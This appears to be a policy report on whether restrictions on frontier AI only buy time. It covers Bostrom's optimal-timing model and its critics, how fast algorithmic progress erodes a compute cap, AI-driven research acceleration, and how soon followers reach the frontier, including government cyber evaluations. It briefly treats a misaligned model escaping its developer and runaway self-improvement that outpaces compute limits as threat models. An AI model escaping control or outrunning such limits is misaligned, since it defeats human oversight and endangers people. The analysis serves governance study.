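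People would also lose less by waiting if medicine improved without superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. They would then lose less from a 50-year wait than from a ten-year wait under current conditions. A restriction on frontier AI would still allow such progress if it exempted medical research, including specialized AI for designing drugs.

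Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to AGI and then perhaps pause briefly before deploying it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest at that point, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. But this case for a late pause depends mostly on technical progress. If researchers still can't align the finished system, most of the expected benefit disappears, and a dangerous system exists throughout the pause.

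### Binder's rule

Someone who cares more about the survival of civilization than about their own lifespan has less to lose by waiting. Binder (2021), whose model Bostrom summarizes, weighs the one-time risk of launching superintelligence against the background hazard from everything else that could destroy humanity. In this model, it is best to wait while the chance of a successful launch is growing, in proportion to its current size, faster than the background hazard rate, and to launch when the two rates are equal.

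Suppose a launch today would have an 80 percent chance of success, and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success even slightly, to more than about 80.08 percent. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, people following this rule would wait about 38 years, until the risk is just under 1 percent. In Bostrom's model, with the same safety progress, they would launch after 9.4 years, at a risk of 19 percent. Most of the difference arises because the yearly risk of waiting in his model is a 2.5 percent chance of one's own death, while here it is a 0.1 percent chance of everyone's death.

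Even a slow decline in launch risk can therefore justify very long delays under Binder's rule. If the risk falls by just 1 percent a year from 50 percent, the best wait is about 170 years. But if nothing ever lowers the risk, the best choice under the rule is to launch immediately, however dangerous the system is, unless failure is certain, because a constant background hazard eventually destroys civilization anyway. The rule is based only on whether civilization survives in the end. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the background catastrophe is on average a thousand years away, and the rule places no value on the lives people would lead in the meantime. It also assumes that only superintelligence can reduce the background hazard.

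### Impatience and future generations

People who discount the future value a year of life less the later it comes. With a 3 percent annual discount rate, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 years today, and one of 1,400 years is worth only about 33. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much. As a result, never launching is better than launching at once if the risk is above about 44 percent, compared with 97 percent without discounting. In the corresponding table, Bostrom finds that with no safety progress one should launch at once if the risk is 20 percent, and never if it is 50 percent or more. But discounting can also favor launching earlier if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people want that better life sooner.

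Counting future generations has a much larger effect. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers how many people could eventually live if humanity settled other star systems, and concludes that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. Every second of delay forgoes an enormous number of lives, but galaxies last for billions of years, while delays that anyone can influence last for years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 percent of it, which is about the same as the expected loss from one percentage point of extinction risk.

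By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay has to lower the risk by only a millionth of a percentage point to be worthwhile. On this view, a restriction that allows even slight improvements in laws or defences is well worth it. A delay that leaves the risk unchanged is worth almost nothing, because ten more years for the present population are negligible beside a billion. The claim that such a delay is worthless is therefore close to true for someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live, but false for someone who cares mainly about people alive today and expects no great medical benefit from AI.

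### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. In one version of his model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year that people use it. The answer depends mainly on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a coefficient of 1, the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive but has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. With a coefficient of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they should not start at all with either coefficient.

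As in Bostrom's model, longer lives raise the acceptable risk. In a second version, people take a single gamble when they adopt AI. With a coefficient of 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent for faster growth alone. If the AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent. This is because rich people gain little from consuming more, but an extra year of life doesn't lose its value in the same way.

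Jones then gives more weight to the future in a version of the model where AI makes people infinitely rich at once. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7 to 3 percent, as *Astronomical Waste* would suggest. If it does, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. This second result appears to conflict with *Astronomical Waste* because Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, whereas *Astronomical Waste* compares success now with success later. If people can still adopt AI after a delay, most future generations get the longer lives anyway.

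Jones mentions that it may be best to delay AI until safety investments have lowered the risk, and to apply these calculations only once nobody can lower it further. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to cover pauses, and added a correction in August 2025 because a coding error had made the search for the best pause stop too early. With the error fixed, some pause is optimal in some of the cases.

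### Whose interests, and who decides

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's conclusions reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, whom many people now alive care about, and that it measures well-being while mostly ignoring what people want. He thinks most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a thousand-year life, would find the question absurd and would certainly not answer 95 percent. He also says developers should not take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject the paper doesn't discuss.

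Several commenters on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper said that people want their children to outlive them and the world to continue, and that some outcomes of badly aligned AI could be worse than death. One pointed to a footnote that allows the chance of catastrophe to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the go/no-go inequality gives the same result for a 97 percent chance of extinction as for a plan to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Hardly anyone would accept that plan, which suggests that average life expectancy is a poor guide to whether the extinction risk is acceptable.

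The online version of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a warning that an overall judgment would have to consider other important factors, and Bostrom concludes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He told commenters that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. Häggström calls the passage that restricts the analysis to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom tell critics that the results are calculations, not recommendations. One commenter expected people to repeat the surgery comparison without the qualifications, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

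A small departure from pure self-interest changes the answer a great deal. One commenter proposed a test in which people give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, by waiting longer than is best for themselves. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, this sacrifice lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to almost 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6. If the risk doesn't fall, the same sacrifice allows a delay of four and a half years, after which the survivors still face the original 50 percent risk.

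## Measurements and experiments: how fast better algorithms weaken a limit on computing power

How long a restriction delays a dangerous AI system depends partly on how quickly the computing power needed to train it falls. Better algorithms reduce that requirement, so a limit on training compute weakens over time even if everyone obeys it. Researchers have tried harder to measure this decline than any other premise behind the claim that restrictions only buy time. Their estimates differ so much that the same limit might hold for two years or for ten.

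### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

The simplest method is to pick a level of capability and find the least compute any model needed to reach it in successive years. If that minimum was 10^24 FLOP in 2023 and 10^23 in 2025, methods improved tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. Researchers can also use data from many models to fit an equation for performance as a function of compute and release date.

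Anson Ho and colleagues fitted such an equation in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), and many later papers start from their estimate. They used over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, which measured how well each model predicted the text in two standard collections. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, so efficiency rose nearly threefold a year. The 90 percent confidence interval for the halving time ran from about 2 to 22 months, so efficiency could have risen by anywhere from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

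Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. Most tests of AI ability are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta built each family with one recipe at several sizes, which shows how much capability extra compute adds when the methods stay the same. They credited the rest of the improvement over time to better methods, with a central estimate of 6 times a year. But the results from the three families differed so much that the range ran from 1 (no progress) to 50. On the central estimate, if training compute were frozen, capability would keep rising at a little over half its recent pace.

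In February 2026 Ho put the rate at about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. This guess includes post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning system, which earlier estimates mostly left out. Ho acknowledges that the evidence is weak. The equations assume, for example, that all labs have equally good methods on any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption alone, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than one of Ho's papers estimated. The guess also implies that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. That seems odd, because their designs look fairly similar.

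Part of the explanation may be better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models on every combination of a published recipe and a public text collection from 2019 to 2025. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together reduced it by a factor of only 1.57 a year. Patel and Han say this figure is so low because the runs were tiny, the tests were easy, and they left out synthetic data (text that AI models write to train other models). They also point out that most of the collections were selected from the same scrape of the web, which limits how much more careful selection can help.

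### Gains that grow with scale

All the yearly rates above assume that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same proportion in small and huge training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They switched components of a small model back to older versions and measured the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. The combined gain from all the changes they tested was less than 10. With published estimates for changes they could not test, the total was still less than 100. The 2024 equation had implied a gain of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

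Most of the gap seems to come from changes whose benefit grows with scale. The largest was the move from LSTMs, older neural networks that read text one piece at a time, to the Transformer, the 2017 design that language models now use. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute an LSTM did to reach an easy target, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating that trend to the size of large 2023 training runs gives a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text adds a factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes account for 88 percent (on a logarithmic scale) of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. If they are right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from developers using these two at ever larger scale.

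That is a long extrapolation, since the largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters. But the result matters a great deal for a limit on compute, because gains that come from scaling up stop when the scaling stops. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version of the paper to estimate the difference. With compute growing as it did, the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 was about 21,400-fold, a halving of the compute requirement every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain was 155-fold, a halving every 13 months, and nearly all of it came from the Transformer. The gain would differ at another fixed scale.

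The rate also depends on the capability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score developers can get from a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six tests, a curve fitted to the earlier models still described the later ones well. On mathematical reasoning, the best score for a given amount of compute kept rising. A test can hide progress if models already score close to its maximum, so the four stable results are weak evidence that methods have stalled. The difference between tests does suggest that a limit on compute could hold back some dangerous abilities for much longer than others.

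### How long a limit would hold

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Suppose some dangerous capability needs $F$ operations today, the limit is $T$, and efficiency improves by a factor $g$ each year. The capability fits under the limit after

$$t = \frac{\ln(F/T)}{\ln g}$$

years. For a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, $F/T$ is 100. At the familiar threefold rate, $t$ is 4.6 divided by 1.1, or about 4.2 years.

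Cheaper chips don't change this figure, since the limit counts operations, but they do affect who can pay for a training run and how easily someone could hide one. Computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year according to Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives an average of 1.5 over six decades. The last column of the table uses 1.3.

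| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Years until 10^26 FLOP shrinks to 10^24 | Years until the capability costs a hundredth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | Patel and Han, small runs | 10.2 | 6.5 |
| 1.9 times | Forethought, compute held fixed | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| 3 times | The 2024 estimate | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 2.0 | 1.8 |

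In the earlier example, a system carries a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, and non-technical protection lowers that risk by 5 percent a year. If somebody builds the system as soon as it fits under the limit, the risk is about 45 percent if that takes two years, 40 percent if it takes 4.2 and 30 percent if it takes ten.

The table understates the delay for capabilities that nobody has reached yet, because a fixed limit postpones a capability longer the later it would have arrived. Without a limit, the compute in the largest training runs also grows, by about 5 times a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A model due in three years would then use about 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP and three years of better methods. Getting the same capability out of 10^24 FLOP would take another 8.6 years of progress at the threefold rate, instead of 4.2. At the tenfold rate, the delay is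 4.1 years.

Regulators could also lower the limit to keep up. At the threefold rate, they would have to lower it from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP over the same 4.2 years. A single H100, an Nvidia chip for AI data centres, performs about 10^15 operations per second at full speed. At a third of that speed, it would perform 10^22 operations in a year. So a limit that at first applied to a few companies would end up applying to anyone who could run one such chip for a year.

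The calculation assumes that nobody has already trained the dangerous model. If somebody has, other developers can use its outputs as training data, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, using 3 percent of the training compute. At the threefold rate, ordinary progress would take more than three years to reduce compute by that much. A limit is therefore more effective if it takes effect before the first dangerous model exists.

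### When research itself is short of compute

So far, methods have improved at the same rate whatever the limit on compute. But researchers test their ideas by training models, so a limit might also slow the discovery of better methods.

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined 36 innovations used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments. Barnett also recorded the speed of the hardware, because some innovations need many chips but hardly any computation. For example, the experiments for one method of spreading training across machines used a negligible number of operations but ran on hardware as fast as 50 H100s.

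Barnett then asked how many of the 36 advances researchers could still have developed under a cap. Capping total operations at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have ruled out about half, and so would capping hardware at eight H100s. Both caps are far stricter than anything in the draft treaty. Even the Transformer would easily have been allowed, since its inventors ran their experiments on one machine whose eight chips were together less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

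These counts could be too low or too high as estimates of the compute that research needs. The papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later work of checking that an idea holds up at scale, so the research used more compute than the counts show. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. The compute used for a typical innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be 10^24 FLOP, excluding innovations that need almost no computation. A cap that would barely have slowed past research might therefore slow future research considerably.

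Counting innovations also gives a small improvement the same weight as the Transformer. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) measured the size of the gains. They divided advances into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. They trained small language models of two sizes for 50,000 steps with and without each change. Each change's compute-equivalent gain is the number of steps the unchanged model needed to reach a given accuracy, divided by the number the changed model needed. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

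| Change | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two rows are simplified forms of attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each word to the others. Both hurt the smaller model and barely hurt the larger one, as one would expect of compute-dependent changes, though neither was useful yet. Published results on larger models provide the evidence that such changes can bring big gains, suggesting a factor of 20 to 50 for the Transformer. Layer normalization keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range, rotary embeddings record word order, and FlashAttention mainly makes better use of the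 chip's memory. The combined gain from these supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. With only two sizes tested, that may not mean much, but it could be a sign that some improvements mostly help small developers.

Josephson (2025), one of the team, guesses in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the total historical gain. The AI forecaster Tom Davidson objected that researchers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress had not slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s.

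The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Inventing the Transformer took little compute, but getting most of its benefit took far more than its inventors used. A cap on compute may therefore do little to stop people from finding such ideas but greatly limit how much they benefit from them.

A limit on computing power might also change which ideas people look for. Barnett warns that scarcity could push researchers toward methods that suit small models. The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small copy of GPT-2 to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible, shows what that could look like. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that 77 successive records since May 2024 have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4, a factor of 32. Some of that speedup comes from using the chips better, and methods tuned to one tiny target may be useless elsewhere. Still, it is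 far faster than the improvement of 1.57 times a year that Patel and Han found with standard recipes at small scale. If a treaty allowed only small training runs, thousands of professional researchers would have a reason to look for such methods.

### Forecasts under a compute slowdown

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the time a human needs for a software task that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while the compute that companies used for research and training also grew exponentially. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which growth in compute lengthens the time horizon, both directly and by making possible the experiments that improve algorithms. In their model, if compute grows half as fast,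 so does the time horizon.

They applied this to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Agents that complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. These dates extend a trend that ended in 2025, so the delays are more informative than the dates. This slowdown is also much milder than a ban, because compute keeps growing.

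Their equation for research can show what a complete freeze would do. It says that

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda},$$

where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $E$ is the compute for experiments, $\lambda$ is how strongly extra compute speeds up research, and $\beta$ is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If $E$ stops growing, so does the supply of experiments, and progress slows down as the easier ideas run out. Starting from a growth rate $g_0$, efficiency after $t$ years is

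$$A(t) = A(0)\,(1 + \beta g_0 t)^{1/\beta}.$$

If progress starts at the threefold rate, $g_0$ is 1.1. A hundredfold gain then takes 4.2 years if the rate stays constant, about 8 years with $\beta$ at 0.25, about 16 with $\beta$ at 0.5, and about 90 with $\beta$ at 1. Nobody knows the right value of $\beta$ for AI, but in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

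A ban on large training runs would not hold $E$ fixed, however, because companies could still fill their data centres with thousands of permitted small experiments. To get the slower erosion, a treaty would have to limit the total compute available for research as well as the size of each run. Even then, research speed would fall by a smaller proportion than compute if it rises with the square root of computing power, as it does in Gan's model and in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

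### AI systems as algorithm researchers

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the bottleneck in research, which rules out a runaway process in which AI systems improve their own algorithms on the chips they already have. If this happened, a compute limit meant to last four years might fail in months.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which its capability grows faster and faster with no extra people or chips. In their rough calculation, this begins once a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since coding agents arrived, a one-point rise has made it about 9 percent more productive. That figure has been rising recently, and they do not rule out that it will pass 15 percent soon.

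Direct tests of AI systems as researchers have given modest results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment from October in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent one that humans had developed and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, and the best agent achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. The experiment covered only one method and a handful of models, and newer models are hard to test in the same way once their training data describes the answer.

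AI systems are better at improving something step by step when there is a clear score. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that tried about 700 changes to a small training program in two days. About 20 helped, and together they shortened training by 11 percent. Andrej Karpathy, the programmer who set it up, had not found them by hand. But in the speedrun, AI is credited with helping on only four of the 77 records. OpenAI's internal figures are similarly mixed. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* that the company's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, but they fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running trained models efficiently.

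This pattern is less reassuring for a compute limit than it looks. Most of the efficiency gain in Patel and Han's experiment came from data, and they report a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training data look like things automated researchers could simply try out. Trial and error on small models might therefore weaken a limit quite quickly, even if AI never invents another architecture as important as the Transformer. But a limit on total compute would also limit how many automated researchers anyone could run and how many experiments they could do.

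### Limits on chips and limits on research

People who make this reply often say that any computer will eventually be able to run a dangerous system. It is a much stronger claim that any computer will be able to train one. If better algorithms cut the computation needed threefold each year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today could be trained on a single H100 within a year after about 8.4 years of progress. At 1.57 times a year, that would take about 20 years of progress. Both figures assume a steady trend across a ten-thousandfold improvement, and there may be a minimum amount of computation below which no method can produce the capability. The largest known gains also came from very few discoveries, so the next one could arrive next year or be decades away.

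Small groups may be further behind than the averages suggest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, roughly a decade of better algorithms made training only about 20 times more efficient, a smaller gain than came from ten years of better chips. A small group that trains its own models gets little of the benefit a large lab gets from the same published idea. It can avoid this problem by downloading a large lab's trained model once it is public, and a limit on training compute doesn't prevent this.

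So a limit on compute alone would most likely delay AI by several years, with its effect gradually running out. Barnett (2026), who also made the catalogue, concludes in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Barnett ranks algorithmic progress among the developments that are almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can withdraw a method once people know it. Forethought draws nearly the opposite lesson from scale-dependent gains. If algorithms improve much more slowly at fixed compute, a hard cap lasts longer than the usual threefold rate implies, and the case for policing research is weaker.

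The disagreement is partly about how fast methods would improve under a cap, which no one has observed at the scale of 10^24 FLOP. If the dangerous capability starts at a hundred times the limit, a few months seems too short for better methods to reach it, on most of the estimates above. If it starts at only three times the limit, methods that improve threefold a year would reach it in a year, and methods that improve tenfold a year would reach it in about six months. The margin between the limit and the danger matters as much as the rate of improvement, and regulators would have to choose that margin without knowing where the danger begins.

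Restricting research while letting training runs grow would probably fail. As Forethought points out, even a badly built Transformer now beats an LSTM by enough that anyone with enough compute would notice. The bigger the permitted runs, the more obvious the best ideas become. Limits on research therefore work best alongside a cap on the size of training runs, where they can slow the rate at which better algorithms weaken the cap.

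Enforcing them would mean keeping track of people. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly, and thinks it helps that relatively few can advance the frontier, because a government would struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. That advantage disappears if AI systems can do the research. Training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and the parameters of the largest open-weight models fit on a portable drive, at about a terabyte.

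## Observations of diffusion: how soon others reach the same capability

The diffusion of AI capabilities (their spread from the first developer to other companies, states and individuals) is easier to observe than the progress of algorithms, because release dates are public and outsiders can test most models. Since 2023, US companies have built every model at the frontier. Chinese companies, several of which publish their models' parameters, have usually matched these models within a year. If a restriction applies to only some developers, this lag largely determines how much delay it produces.

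### Two effects of falling costs

Training a program to label the photographs in a standard test collection with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Heim and Pilz use this example in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* to introduce two effects of cheaper training. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys more performance, so the developers who could already afford the old level move beyond it. The distinction comes from a longer paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

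Suppose a leading company spends $r$ times as much on training as a follower, and the cost of any given capability falls by a factor of $g$ a year for both of them. The follower then reaches each capability

$$t = \frac{\ln r}{\ln g}$$

years after the leader. If algorithms improve threefold a year and computing power gets 1.3 times cheaper, $g$ is 3.9, and a company with a tenth of the leader's budget is 1.7 years behind. It also stays 1.7 years behind, because each fall in costs helps the leader just as much. A small company may soon be able to afford today's best model without having gained on the leader at all.

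This assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone has the same methods and chips. In practice, the leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which widens the gap. The gap narrows if performance reaches a ceiling, or if a leader publishes its model's parameters, which saves everyone else the cost of training.

The claim that a restriction only buys time relies on the access effect. The performance effect means that the biggest spenders will usually encounter a new danger some time before everyone else. Heim and Pilz call this interval a critical period. It is also called an adaptation buffer, since people can use it to prepare defences. The leader can warn governments and use its stronger model to find and repair software flaws before anyone has a weaker model that can exploit them. That may not work in biology, where attack could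 be much easier than defence. Some dangerous biological models may also not need much computing power, in which case a small laboratory could build one first.

An adaptation buffer is also more useful against misuse than against misalignment. A model that could help criminals break into hospitals does little harm while only a careful developer has it. But if the danger is a misaligned model escaping from its developer, the first copy is already dangerous. A warning then helps only if early systems are weak enough to fail without doing irreparable damage.

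The effect of a restriction therefore depends heavily on whom it applies to. Holding back only the followers lengthens the buffer, while holding back only the leader shortens it by letting the followers catch up, and one of them may then be the first to meet the next danger.

### How long the followers take

A lag in months is the time since the best models first matched the follower's current performance. The follower's score rarely equals a leading model's exactly, so an analyst has to choose which leading model to compare it with. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 notes that picking the nearest leading model above or below the follower biases the result in one direction or the other, and prefers to fit smooth trend lines.

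Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the world's best models, using a capability index that combines many tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six months if the open-weight model had to have a strictly higher score. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. It scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi had not caught up with Gemini under the strict rule, but it may have under the looser one, because the uncertainty range for Kimi's score is 148 to 159.

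The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before. DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of only two months. CAISI used a method from exam design, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions, to estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together.

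The choice of tests explains the difference. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public. DeepSeek's model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 97 percent to 92 on a public mathematics contest, but lost by 44 percent to 60 on an unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages. Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones.

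The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in one dangerous ability, breaking into computer systems. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks that take many steps to attack. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the networks. For open-weight models from most of 2025, the institute had measured lags of six to ten months.

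| Follower | Tests | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | General | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | Epoch AI | 4 months on average, or 6 by the strict rule |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | CAISI | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | CAISI | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | UK AISI | 4 to 7 months |
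| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

Most of these figures lie between four and eight months, and they show no clear trend. Some commentators think the lag has nearly disappeared. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as concluding that the gap between US and Chinese models "has effectively closed", since Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7 percent in March. But this is a difference in scores, and even a small one can take months to make up. Others expect the lag to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on the copying of US models.

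All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Leading developers don't always release their best models, so the delay between a capability first existing and anyone being able to download a model that has it is probably longer than the table suggests. The extra time helps defenders only if the developer tells them what is coming.

Capabilities reach individuals almost as fast as they reach rival companies. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. The finding applies to running a model that somebody else has trained, not to training one from scratch.

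### When an average hides a threshold

A lag in average scores can be a poor guide to the lag in a dangerous ability. Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, and the two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2, 32 percent to 24, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running one's own code on the target. The best US models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

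The results were more worrying on a simulated company network with 32 steps between the first foothold and full control. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best US models, yet it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. An attacker can try again, and if each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, ten attempts have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. UK AISI estimates that a run of the same length with GLM-5.2 costs roughly $46. The simulation is easier than most real targets because nobody is defending the network and the builders deliberately left a path through it.

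A model can also be behind the frontier and still be dangerous. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A US model could have done the same half a year earlier, but that lag does not make the attacks less dangerous to people whose browsers are out of date.

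Progress in cyber abilities also comes in jumps. UK AISI recorded some of its largest in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It cautions that the four-to-seven-month lag it reports for open-weight models does not predict whether they will make the same jumps. Their developers could take much longer if they need a new idea, or less time if they only need to copy one.

### Chip export controls since 2022

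In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slower chips for the Chinese market that complied with the rules, and a year later the government restricted those too. These restrictions are the closest thing to an experiment in slowing down one group of developers but not another.

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, projected that by 2027 a company limited to older chips would pay about ten times as much for the same training run. Better algorithms were halving the compute needed for a given capability every eight to nine months, so they would offset a tenfold cost increase in 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years. The study therefore forecast that restricted developers would be "only two to three years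 behind the frontier". This assumed that the controls stayed as strict as they were and worked as well as possible, and that new algorithms remained widely available.

The gap in domestic computing power is now large. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the capacity of an AI data centre in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. The site is one of the largest in China and has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projects 141,000 by early 2028.

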